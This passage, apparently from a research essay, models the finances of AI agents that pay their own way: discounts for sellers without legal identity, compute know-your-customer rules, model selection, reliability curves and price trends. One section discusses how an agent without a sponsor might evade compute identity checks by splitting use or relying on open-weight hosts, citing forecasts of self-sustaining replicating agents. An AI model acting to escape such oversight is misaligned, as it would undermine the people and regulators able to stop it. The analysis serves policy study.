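Here q is the extra chance of paying for nothing, k is the customer's extra cost of checking the seller, and P is the normal price. If a $20 report is worth exactly $20 to the customer, an extra 10 percent chance of paying for nothing and $1 of checking justify a 15 percent discount. A customer who valued the report at more than $20 would lose more if it never arrived, and so would want a larger discount.

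Suppose a person registers a small company for the agent but doesn't guarantee its work. Customers can sue the company, but it owns nothing except the agent's balance. The agent costs $1 an hour and sells 50 reports a month. The discount, the sales and the cost of access are assumptions.

| Line | Dollars a month | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 50 reports at $20 | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Operating cost | −730 | +270 |
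| Customers' discount (15%) | −150 | +120 |
| Card fees | −40 | +80 |
| Access ($1,200 over 12 months) | −100 | −20 |

The agent loses $20 a month but would make $270 as an ordinary seller. The discount accounts for more than half of the difference. The agent breaks even only if customers accept a discount of less than 13 percent, which some might do because they can ask their bank to reverse a bad charge. At 5 percent, the agent would make $77 a month. But if the bank closed the account after three months, access would cost $400 a month, and at the original discount the agent would lose $320 a month.

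The $40 in card fees counts as a cost because the agent has to pay it. It is not strictly a penalty for lacking an identity, since identified sellers pay card fees too.

An agent that accepted stablecoins without a company would save the card fees and the cost of access. But its customers would have no bank to appeal to and nobody to sue, so they would probably want a bigger discount. If the discount exceeded 27 percent, the agent would make a loss even before paying any conversion fees.

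### Whether sellers could refuse unidentified buyers

An agent with money still has to buy computing power, and governments could require sellers to identify their customers. People who study AI policy disagree about how well this would work.

One argument that verifying customers would work is that data centres operate openly, with premises, an electricity bill and a bank, whereas criminals hide what they do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large cloud providers verify customers above a set amount of computing, keep records for inspectors and refuse anyone they cannot verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes checks on a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose, and says that providers' existing records already contain the main information needed for monitoring. Growth would also make agents easier to find, since a group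 that rents a thousand processors is more conspicuous than one that rents a single server.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that many sellers already have suitable processors, and strict rules in one country don't bind sellers in another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* accepts that a customer refused by one provider could split its use among others. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argues that an agent able to earn the dollar an hour its processor costs could become like an endemic virus, present everywhere at a low level and hard to eliminate. This is a forecast, and he cites no attempt to stop such an agent.

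Inference is also harder to police than training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that checks on training apply to large customers with long jobs, while inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. It also cites the view that capable open-weight models make such checks partly obsolete, because a few cloud companies no longer control where models run.

Some critics object to the checks themselves. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* accepts them in limited cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems, but argues that broad requirements would threaten privacy and discourage speech and innovation, and might not lead to enforcement. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes the criticism that identity checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy rules.

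In November 2026, the US Commerce Department extended its export rules to some sales of computing capacity as a service. It had previously advised that such sales fell outside those rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China and other restricted countries. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

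An H100 counts for about 15,800 of those units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. An agent that rented an eight-H100 server would use about 1 percent of the threshold. The rule shows that a government can make data centres ask who their customers are, but it was not written to catch small anonymous buyers.

The newsletter Agent Pulse reports that Google Cloud and the Solana Foundation have launched a gateway where buyers can pay for cloud and model services per request, using a crypto wallet instead of an account. However, Google still controls its services and could presumably add an identity check or refuse a wallet.

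Much of the disagreement is about scale. Regulators could probably stop an unidentified buyer from renting hundreds of processors for long, but stopping one that spends $24 a day is harder to justify. If an identity check costs the provider $2, that is a small expense for a customer who spends $730 a month, but it is about 36 times the price of a single 5.5-cent request. A provider could therefore ask for identification only once a customer's total spending passed a limit. Proposals of this kind set the limit with the training of large models in mind. A limit low enough to catch a single agent would also catch many ordinary developers, and the privacy objection is strongest in their case.

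Partial enforcement can be modeled as a higher price. If unidentified buyers paid 10 percent more for everything in the example, the agent's loss would grow from $20 to $93 a month. Identity checks could shut an agent out of the leading closed models completely, because only a few companies sell them. An open-weight model has many hosts, so stricter checks at some of them would mainly leave the agent with fewer and possibly more expensive hosts.

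### Working through a human principal

Most of these costs disappear if a person or firm agrees to act as the agent's principal, the party that signs its contracts, holds its accounts and is legally responsible for its work. Customers then have someone to sue, so they don't need a discount. If the principal already has a company and a bank account, the agent also avoids the cost of access. In the example, the agent would pay $44 in card fees and have a surplus of $226 a month.

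The principal will want a share. If that share is 20 percent of sales, the agent keeps $26 a month, but at 25 percent it loses $24 a month. A share of profits would be safer for the agent, because paying it could not turn a profit into a loss.

A principal also takes on financial risk. The $12,431 of mostly false invoices in Bottleneck Labs' second trial equals more than five years of income for a principal who earns $200 a month, and customers who had paid would have sought refunds from the principal. A cautious principal would check the agent's work, and the cost of that time would come out of the same $226.

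The agent also can't enforce the arrangement. It can't sue a principal who keeps the whole surplus, and the principal holds the bank account. A principal who wants the income to continue has a financial reason to leave the agent enough to cover its operating cost, but no more than that. Such an agent could pay all its bills and still be at the lowest of Qu and colleagues' four levels, because the principal can stop it by closing an account.

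## Finding the cheapest model that can pay its way

Whoever holds an agent's accounts, someone has to choose the model it runs on. A cheap model saves money on every attempt but fails more often, while a strong model can cost more than the job pays. The expected profit from one attempt is

s × P − C

where s is the success rate, P is the price of the job and C is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose a job takes four hours with either of two models. Model A costs $1 an hour and succeeds 10 percent of the time. Model B costs $8 an hour and succeeds 60 percent of the time.

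| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $4 | $32 |
| Cost per accepted job | $40 | $53.33 |
| Expected profit if the job pays $40 | $0 | −$8 |
| Expected profit if the job pays $100 | $6 | $28 |

A has the lower cost per accepted job, but B earns more than four times as much on the $100 job because it completes six jobs in ten instead of one. B is the better choice when the price is above

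(C_B − C_A) ÷ (s_B − s_A)

which is $28 divided by 0.5, or $56. The same numbers give a quick test for any cheaper model. The saving per attempt divided by the price of the job is the drop in success rate that the agent can afford. A saving of $28 justifies a drop of 28 percentage points on a $100 job and 70 points on a $40 job. Switching from B to A costs 50 points.

This comparison assumes that jobs are scarce. If $100 jobs were plentiful and the agent had only $32, it could make one attempt with B and expect to gain $28, or eight attempts with A and expect to gain $48. The chance of losing the whole $32 is similar, at 40 percent with B and 43 percent with A. But an agent usually has to pay to find each job. If it spends $40 on bids for every job it wins, as in the earlier freelance example, a $200 job loses $24 on average with A and earns $48 on average with B.

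Retrying a failed job with the cheap model is also less promising than it looks, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of the same task all succeeded or all failed 83 percent of the time, against about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. If A could always do one job in ten and never the other nine, ten tries at a single job would produce at least one success 10 percent of the time, against 65 percent if each try had an independent 10 percent chance.

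### When failed work costs extra

If each failure also brings a penalty F, such as a refund, expected profit becomes

s × P − (1 − s) × F − C

Because A fails more often than B, each dollar of penalty takes a dollar off the job price at which B starts to do better than A. A $20 penalty lowers that price from $56 to $36. With that penalty, the $40 job loses $18 per attempt with A and $16 with B, so the agent should turn it down.

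*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of a start-up, sets the penalty for a missed deadline at 35 percent of the advertised price. With that penalty, A would lose $25.50 on the $100 job and B would earn $14. A would lose money however much the job paid, because the penalties for its nine failures would total more than three times the payment for its one success. The same is true of any model with a success rate below 26 percent.

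### How success falls as jobs get longer

Success rates depend on how long the job would take a skilled human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes the simplest relationship. If a job is a chain of steps and any failed step ruins it, a constant chance of failure per unit of time gives

s = 0.5^(t ÷ T)

where t is the length of the job and T is the model's 50 percent time horizon. T acts as a half-life, and doubling the length of a job squares the chance of success.

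In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter, k:

s = 0.5^((t ÷ T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the chance of failure per minute falls as the job goes on. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The table shows both curves for a model with a four-hour horizon.

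| Length of job | Half-life model | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 82% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 63% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | 6% |

The Weibull curve predicts higher success rates than the half-life model on long jobs but lower ones on short jobs. At 80 percent reliability, the longest possible job is 77 minutes under the half-life model and 36 minutes under the Weibull curve. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, which would mean 40 to 60 minutes here. A Weibull curve with k between about 0.63 and 0.82 gives the same range.

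The curves are almost useless for customers who need 99 percent reliability, because they disagree so widely. Jobs could last three and a half minutes under the half-life model but only 12 seconds under the Weibull curve. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. An agent selling highly reliable work would have to measure its success on that work directly.

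Zhao argues that these curves cannot show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as a job goes on. Suppose half of all jobs have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours. The average success rate would be 45 percent at four hours and 36 percent at eight. A single half-life that fitted the four-hour figure would give only 20 percent at eight hours, so the chance of failure seems to decline even though it is constant within every job. An agent that could recognise the easier jobs in advance and take only those would succeed on 71 percent of the ones that last eight hours. It would gain more from choosing jobs by type than by length.

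Zhao examined METR's repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. For five leading models in the older of two data sets, the rate appeared to rise, but only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested tasks at different lengths in 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the half-life pattern fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop did. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. An agent with that pattern should look for jobs just below the critical length.

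The choice between A and B can change with the length of the job. The next table uses each curve to extend their success rates on the four-hour job to other job lengths, assuming the agent takes as long as a person would.

| Length of job | A, half-life | B, half-life | A, Weibull | B, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1.78 | $9.09 | $2.72 | $9.99 |
| 4 hours | $40 | $53 | $40 | $53 |
| 8 hours | $800 | $178 | $262 | $139 |

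These are costs per accepted job. A is cheaper up to about five hours on either curve, and B is much cheaper at eight.

Even for B, long jobs are a poor use of the money. If customers pay $25 for each hour of the job's length, B's expected profit under the half-life model is $14 on a one-hour job but only $8 on an eight-hour one. Eight one-hour jobs would have an expected profit of $112, less the cost of finding eight customers.

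The curves come from software tasks and may not apply to other work, such as the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, where success did not fall as projects got longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives current software-task horizons at both reliability levels.

### A simulated start-up with a real model bill

YC-Bench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, measures both what models earn and what they cost. An agent runs a simulated company for a year, starting with $200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts from a marketplace and assigns staff to them. Salaries rise with every completed contract. About a third of clients are dishonest and secretly increase the work after the agent accepts a contract, so the agent almost always misses the deadline. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and must write down anything it will need later.

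Twelve models made three runs each, and five made a profit on average. The table shows averages for five of the twelve. The funds are simulated, but running the models costs real money.

| Model | Final funds | Model bill | Profit per dollar of model bill | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,270,000 | $86.07 | $12,400 | 0 of 3 |
| GLM-5 | $1,210,000 | $7.62 | $132,500 | 0 of 3 |
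| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | $1.83 | $106,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | $18.06 | loss | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | $5.03 | loss | 2 of 3 |

Sonnet cost more than twice as much to run as GLM-5, an open-weight model, yet lost nearly half its starting money. In one run, it wrote itself a rule to do one job at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. Opus rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and used them to avoid dishonest clients. Half of the twelve models accepted contracts from dishonest clients more often than random choice would have.

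He and colleagues compare models by revenue per dollar spent on running them. The open-weight Kimi-K2.5 ranks first, with 2.5 times the revenue per dollar of Gemini 3 Flash. That revenue includes money the company then spent on salaries. Kimi went bankrupt in one of its three runs, and Opus ended with about three times as much money as Kimi on average.

Profit per dollar can mislead too, because an agent with only one company to run cannot invest its savings on inference in another. If the simulated money were real, Opus would be the best choice, since it earned $60,000 more than GLM-5 for an extra $78 in inference costs. If real profits were a thousandth of the simulated ones, Opus would make $984 after its model bill and GLM-5 would make $1,002. The two models would do equally well at about 1/765 of the simulated profits, or roughly $1,300 for the year.

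The $60,000 difference could easily be due to chance, since one of Opus's three runs ended at $750,000. GLM-5 therefore looks like the safer purchase for a small business, although agents in YC-Bench, as in Vending-Bench, didn't have to find their own customers.

### Sending easy steps to a cheaper model

An agent does not have to use one model for everything. Routing means sending each step to the cheapest model that can do it. If the agent tries a cheap model first and turns to an expensive one when the cheap one fails, the average cost of a step is

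c + (1 − q) × C

where c and C are now the costs of a step with each model, and q is the share of steps that the cheap model can do. This is less than C whenever q is greater than c ÷ C. If the expensive model costs eight times as much, trying the cheap one first saves money as long as it can do more than one step in eight.

*EcoAgent-Bench* uses that price ratio in 100 questions that test the choice of model. A small model answered half of them correctly in all three attempts. It failed the other half every time, but a frontier model usually answered those correctly. Using the frontier model for every question would cost 800 units, trying the small model first would cost 500, and choosing the right model for each question in advance would cost 450. Trying the small model first works only if the agent can tell when an answer is wrong, and checking answers also costs money.

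Suppose the four-hour job has 40 steps of equal length, and the agent gives 30 easy ones to A and the other 10 to B. An attempt then costs $11 instead of $32, but undetected errors can quickly cancel that saving.

| Extra failures by A on each easy step | Success rate | Profit at $40 | Profit at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $13.00 | $49.00 |
| 1% | 44% | $6.75 | $33.38 |
| 3% | 24% | −$1.38 | $13.06 |

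With no extra failures, routing turns B's $8 loss on the $40 job into a $13 profit. If A fails on an extra 3 percent of its steps, the $40 job loses money again, and the $100 job earns less than half of what B would earn alone. Switching models can also raise costs, because the new model has to read the record of the job without the old model's cache.

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could design an economical system themselves. Each agent had to build a customer-service agent from a company's records. It could choose from about twenty closed and open-weight models and had a limit on the average cost per conversation. Overspending by 10 percent took 10 percentage points off the score. The best builder, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9 percent of test conversations, compared with 82.2 percent for a reference design by experts.

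Much of that gap came from missing or misunderstood requirements, so it doesn't measure routing alone. But the builders also spent too much in some cases and too little in others, and they tended to keep the first design that worked. For now, an agent's sponsor may need to pay a person to set up the routing.

### Whether agents can judge what they can afford

An agent with a small balance needs to estimate what the rest of a job will cost. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models and replayed them turn by turn. At each turn, they asked the model to estimate a range for its remaining cost or to say that it could no longer finish. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and a simulated warehouse.

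The models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it in all 20 combinations of model and task type. After using 60 percent of the budget on runs that later failed, they still put the chance of success above 70 percent. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating, with a correlation of about 0.35, so choosing a stronger model does little to ensure the agent stops in time.

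Stopping whenever a model warned that the task was impossible still saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If stopping early halved the cost of B's failures and lowered its success rate by three points, an attempt at the four-hour job would cost about $25 instead of $32, and the loss on the $40 job would shrink from $8 to $2.32. On jobs that pay more than about $229, however, stopping early would lose more income than it saved in costs.

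An agent can also fail by spending too little. In EcoAgent-Bench, three agents given priced tools completed only 3.9 to 24.0 percent of the tasks correctly within budget. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average cost of the three but the highest cost per success. In 115 attempts at questions that needed the expensive research tool, it never used the tool, and it gave up in 45 of them. In a separate test, when the budget was raised enough to pay for the tool, GPT-5.4's use of it rose from 0 to only 3 percent.

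Training can improve this behaviour. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small open-weight Qwen models to carry out requests by writing code. They told the models at every turn how much of their budget remained. Before training, the larger model completed 37 percent of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one completed 19 percent.

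Training models with a penalty for overspending made them succeed within budget more often, including on budgets and tasks they had not seen. When limited to ten steps, these models made almost two software requests per step, while a model trained only to complete the task made about one.

The size of the penalty for overspending mattered. A rule that gave no credit for work over budget came within 3.3 percentage points of the best method on average. A harsher rule, which scored any overspending as worse than failure, kept models within budget most reliably but fell 6 points short of the best method, perhaps because it made them too hesitant near the limit. The experiments limited steps, tokens and software requests rather than dollars. A self-funding agent would also have to recover the cost of its training.

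### What open-weight and closed models could sell

The hour priced earlier cost 90 cents with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.50 with the closed Claude Fable 5.2, so DeepSeek would save $10.40 on a four-hour job. On a $200 job, that saving would make up for a success rate only about 5 percentage points lower. Fable scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, so DeepSeek would need about 36 percent to earn as much after costs. The runner-up, also a closed model, scored only about half as high as Fable. On a $40 job, DeepSeek would need only about 15 percent.

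Large freelance projects therefore suit the strongest closed model, especially if the customer can penalise bad work. Open-weight models have a better chance with short, low-priced tasks that a program can check, such as extracting data from documents. Suppose an agent sells answers for 5.5 cents, the average x402 payment in one recent count, and each answer requires 20,000 tokens of new input and 500 of output. The model call would cost about 3 cents with DeepSeek and 18 cents with Fable.

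Open-weight models are not always cheaper than closed ones. In τ^τ-Bench, the largest budgets were enough for Claude Opus 5 or the open-weight Kimi K3, while the smallest suited the closed Claude Haiku 4.5 or a small Qwen model. Open-weight models also vary widely in ability. In YC-Bench, the open-weight GLM-5 nearly matched the best closed model, while Qwen 3.5, also open-weight, went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

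If identity checks kept an agent from using the strongest closed models, it could not take on the large projects that need them, even if clients would pay enough to cover the models' cost.

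## How falling prices and rising reliability move the break-even point

A model that costs too much for a job today may be cheap enough in two years. Three trends determine whether it will be:

cost per accepted job = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

If the price per token halves, token use triples and the success rate rises from 40 to 60 percent, the cost per accepted job does not change. Falling token prices alone therefore do not show that agents are getting closer to breaking even.

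### Why estimates of the price fall differ so much

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 7 percent to 900-fold a year. The largest come from Epoch AI, which tracked the price of matching older models' scores on six benchmarks. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions at 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI calculates that the price of matching that score fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the price fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, but the fastest falls were recent and may not last.

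In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each benchmark in full, which depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI also priced completed tasks and found a 13-fold yearly fall, which Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 newsletter.

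Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built the kind of price index that statistical agencies use for computers, combining benchmark scores into one capability number per model. Zhu estimates that list prices at constant capability fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent range of 10 to 59 percent. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

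| Estimate | What stays fixed | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Score on one benchmark | A token | Three years to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Level of performance | A completed task | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark | A full benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Du | Price tier | A token | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |
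| Zhu | Capability on many benchmarks | A token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | The model itself | A token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

These estimates can all be right, because they measure different things over different years. The three largest track the lowest price of a given level of performance, while Zhu's 1.7-fold fall covers all the models on sale. A small model can also match GPT-4 on one set of questions without matching it on other tasks, so a scale built from many benchmarks should show a slower fall.

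An agent can switch to the cheapest adequate model, and Zhu's estimate, like the larger ones, accounts for this by following the cheapest models. Among models above the 75th percentile of capability in January 2025, Zhu found that the lowest token price fell 57 percent a year, or 2.3-fold. For the cost of a task to fall 13-fold a year, the tokens needed per task would also have to fall more than fivefold a year.

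Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the November revision of the paper withdraws the result reported in the August version. One of the revised series falls 38 percent a year, another rises 36 percent and a third more than doubles, but all of them are consistent with no change. The token counts behind them were measured only once, in summer 2026, so they cannot show whether a model's token use changed over time. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found cheapest for their level, so they cannot be used to confirm or contradict the 13-fold fall.

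Half of the fall in the index came in February and September 2025, when Zhu's data first included cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. OpenAI has since cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna sharply, but an agent that moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra would pay 60 percent more for input.

### Fewer tokens for old work, more for new

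Newer models often need far fewer tokens than older ones to do the same task. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that in April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to solve about 27 percent of a set of university-level maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million. Even if each GPT-5.2 token had cost three times as much as an o4-mini token, the total cost would have fallen by 65 percent.

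The best available performance has become more expensive over the same years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. On the PhD-level science questions, progress at a fixed cost was about half as fast as overall progress.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a reason to expect this to continue. Training by trial and error lets models do harder tasks largely by making longer outputs useful. Harder tasks also often need more steps, and in longer jobs the agent has to reread a longer record at every step.

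An agent with a better model will therefore probably use fewer tokens per job if it keeps writing the same reports, but more if it moves on to work that was previously too hard.

### Rising rents for processors

Hardware is getting more expensive to rent, which is unusual for ageing computer equipment. Asianet Newsable reports that rents rose 160 percent for Nvidia's H200 processor and 120 percent for the newer B200 between January and late October 2026. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. Its article *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that on 1 October the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly prices from $3.85 to $4.50 for the H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for the B200.

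The size of the increase depends on the index. *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026) cites Silicon Data figures in which B200 rents rose only from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. EconoTimes reported a B200 rent of $9.52 in late November, so much of the remaining increase may have come in the autumn, but the indices use different data and do not form one series.

Higher processor rents slow the fall in token prices but do not necessarily reverse it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition. If rents rise 35 percent in the same year, the cost still falls about 2.2-fold. An operator who keeps the same open-weight model on the same type of processor gets none of the algorithmic gain and pays the full 35 percent increase. Better algorithms may also be helping to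 raise rents, since old processors stay useful for longer when each can do more work.

### What longer time horizons are worth

METR measures time horizons on software tasks. Its January 2026 figures show the 50 percent time horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

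The table shows how longer horizons would change the cost per accepted job if they carried over to other work. It uses the half-life model and a cost of $5 per hour of job length.

| Time horizon | 4-hour job: success rate | 4-hour job: cost | 16-hour job: success rate | 16-hour job: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 40% | $50 | 2.6% | $3,125 |
| 6 hours | 63% | $32 | 16% | $500 |
| 12 hours | 80% | $25 | 40% | $200 |
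| 24 hours | 89% | $22 | 63% | $126 |

Raising the horizon from three hours to 24 cuts the cost of the long job by 96 percent, but that of the short job by only 55 percent. The short job cannot cost less than one $20 attempt, however reliable the model becomes. Under these assumptions, doubling the horizon saves more than halving the token price if the agent currently succeeds less than 25 percent of the time, and less if it succeeds more often.

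### A projection to December 2028

Zhu finds that the whole fall in quality-adjusted prices came from better models entering at prices similar to those of the models they surpassed. A buyer can use that progress to get better work at the old price or the same work at a lower price, but can't get both gains in full. Adding the full fall in price to the full gain in quality would therefore count the same progress twice.

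The projection therefore splits the two years into one of improving quality, followed by one of falling costs at that quality. In December 2028, the agent uses a model as good as the best one from December 2027. The projection starts with the four-hour report, which costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time.

In the slow case, the horizon doubles every seven months during the first year, and the better model needs three times as many tokens, in line with the lowest estimate of rising frontier costs. In the second year, token prices fall by 40 percent and token use stays the same. In the fast case, the horizon doubles every 89 days and the better model needs no extra tokens. The cost then falls about 13-fold in the second year. The division of that fall between lower token prices and lower token use is an assumption.

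| | December 2026 | 2028, slow case | 2028, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token | 100% | 60% | 25% |
| Tokens per attempt | 100% | 300% | 31% |
| Cost of one attempt | $20 | $36 | $1.55 |
| Success rate | 40% | 76% | 95% |
| **Cost per accepted job** | **$50** | **$47** | **$1.63** |

The two cases differ almost 30-fold, mostly because of token use and token prices. The difference in success rates accounts for only a factor of 1.25.

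In the slow case, the agent could instead keep a model of today's quality and use both years of progress to cut its costs. An attempt would then cost $7.20 and an accepted job $18, compared with $47 for an accepted job with the better model. But if the report sells for $200 and the platform keeps 10 percent, each job won would bring in an average of $65 after inference, compared with $101 with the better model. The better model is therefore still worth buying if jobs are hard to find.

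Cheaper inference lowers the required hire rate less than it lowers the cost per accepted job. With the $2 charge per bid from the freelance example, the agent needs to win 4.8 percent of its bids to break even in 2026. That falls to 2.9 percent in the slow case and 1.2 percent in the fast one. In the fast case, the cost per accepted job falls by 97 percent but the required hire rate falls by only 75 percent, because the platform has no reason to cut its bid charge when models get cheaper.

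### When customers' prices fall too

The projection's weakest assumption is that the price of the report stays at $200, because the customer and every other seller can buy the same models. In the slow case, the required hire rate would return to 4.8 percent if the price of the report fell to $141. In the fast case, it would return to that level if the price fell to about $51, and a customer who could produce a similar report for $1.63 might not be willing to pay $51.

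So far, the prices customers pay have not always fallen as fast as costs. Huxiu reported a 13 percent fall in pay for generative AI and creative contracts on Upwork, much smaller than the 40 percent yearly fall in Zhu's index, though the periods differ and the mix of contracts may have changed. While people still do most of a type of work, their pay helps keep the price up, and an early agent can benefit from the gap between price and cost but can't count on the same gap two years later.

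A fall in both running costs and selling prices can even leave an agent without a sponsor worse off. The report-selling agent in the example on legal identity lost $20 a month. Suppose its running cost and the price of a report both halve.

| Line | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 50 reports | +$1,000 | +$500 |
| Operating cost | −$730 | −$365 |
| Customers' discount | −$150 | −$100 |
| Card fees | −$40 | −$27 |
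| Access to an account | −$100 | −$100 |
| **Result** | **−$20** | **−$92** |

The discount rises from 15 to 20 percent of the price because checking an unknown seller still costs the customer $1. The flat part of the card fee and the cost of access don't fall either. A seller with an established identity and none of these costs would still make $135. Lower prices might attract more buyers. The agent would break even at 63 reports a month if it could write the extra 13 without running longer.

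### Improvements that matter most without a sponsor

Cheaper access to payments and cheaper ways to prove reliability would help this agent more than they would help an established firm. Halving the cost of access alone would save it $50 a month, while a firm that already has a bank account would save nothing.

Better reliability helps every seller, but it can reduce the advantage of having a person check the work. Suppose a firm pays a person $10 to check each attempt and delivers only the good ones. At a 40 percent success rate, the firm spends $25 on checking per accepted job. An agent without a checker avoids that cost but delivers bad work to six customers in ten. At a 95 percent success rate, the firm spends $10.53 on checking per accepted job, and the unchecked agent delivers bad work to only one customer in 20.

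Progress in open-weight models matters especially to an agent that can't use closed ones because of identity checks. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that open models trail the frontier by a few months to a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics processor trail it by a year or less. Models that small could run on many more machines, so it would be harder for a few large hosts to shut the agent out by refusing to serve it.

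The same lag in months creates a larger gap in reliability when the frontier moves quickly. Suppose the best closed model has a 24-hour horizon and succeeds on 89 percent of four-hour jobs. If horizons double every seven months, an open model a year behind has a horizon of about seven hours and succeeds on 68 percent of those jobs. If they double every 89 days, its horizon is 1.4 hours and it succeeds on 14 percent. For any fixed job, the gap in success rates eventually closes as both models approach 100 percent, but by then many other sellers can do the job too.

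An agent limited to open models may not benefit from all of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues find that costs fell slightly faster when they included closed models, and they attribute the difference to competition cutting closed providers' profit margins. Hosts of open models have smaller margins to cut, and they must cover rising rents.

An agent gets most of the savings from falling prices only if it changes models. If it stayed with its first model and that model's price fell 7 percent a year, a $20 attempt would still cost about $17 after two years. A sponsor can have someone test each new release, but an agent without a sponsor has to pay for the tests itself. If it spent $200 on trial jobs to find a model that did the same work for $12 an attempt, it would need 25 attempts to recover the money.

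## What competition does to agents' earnings

If an agent is paid $50 for a job that costs $5 to do, the $45 profit gives someone else a reason to start a second agent. Economists call it free entry when anyone who sees a profit can start competing for it. Entry is easier with agents than with most businesses because a copy of a working agent needs computing power and an account but no training.

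### From a $50 job to no profit

Suppose customers order 1,000 short translations a day at $50 each, and any agent can produce an acceptable one at a cost of $5. A new agent that charges $49 takes work from the others and still makes $44 a job. The next agent charges $48. The undercutting stops at $5, because a lower bid would lose money. The table assumes customers order 20 more translations a day for every dollar the price falls.

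| Price | Translations a day | Agents' profit | Paid for computing | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 | – |
| $30 | 1,400 | $35,000 | $7,000 | $24,000 |
| $10 | 1,800 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $56,000 |
| $5 | 1,900 | $0 | $9,500 | $65,250 |

Customers gain more than the agents lose, because the lower price also attracts 900 new orders. The agents do almost twice as much work as before but make no profit, while the owners of the computing power take in almost twice as much.

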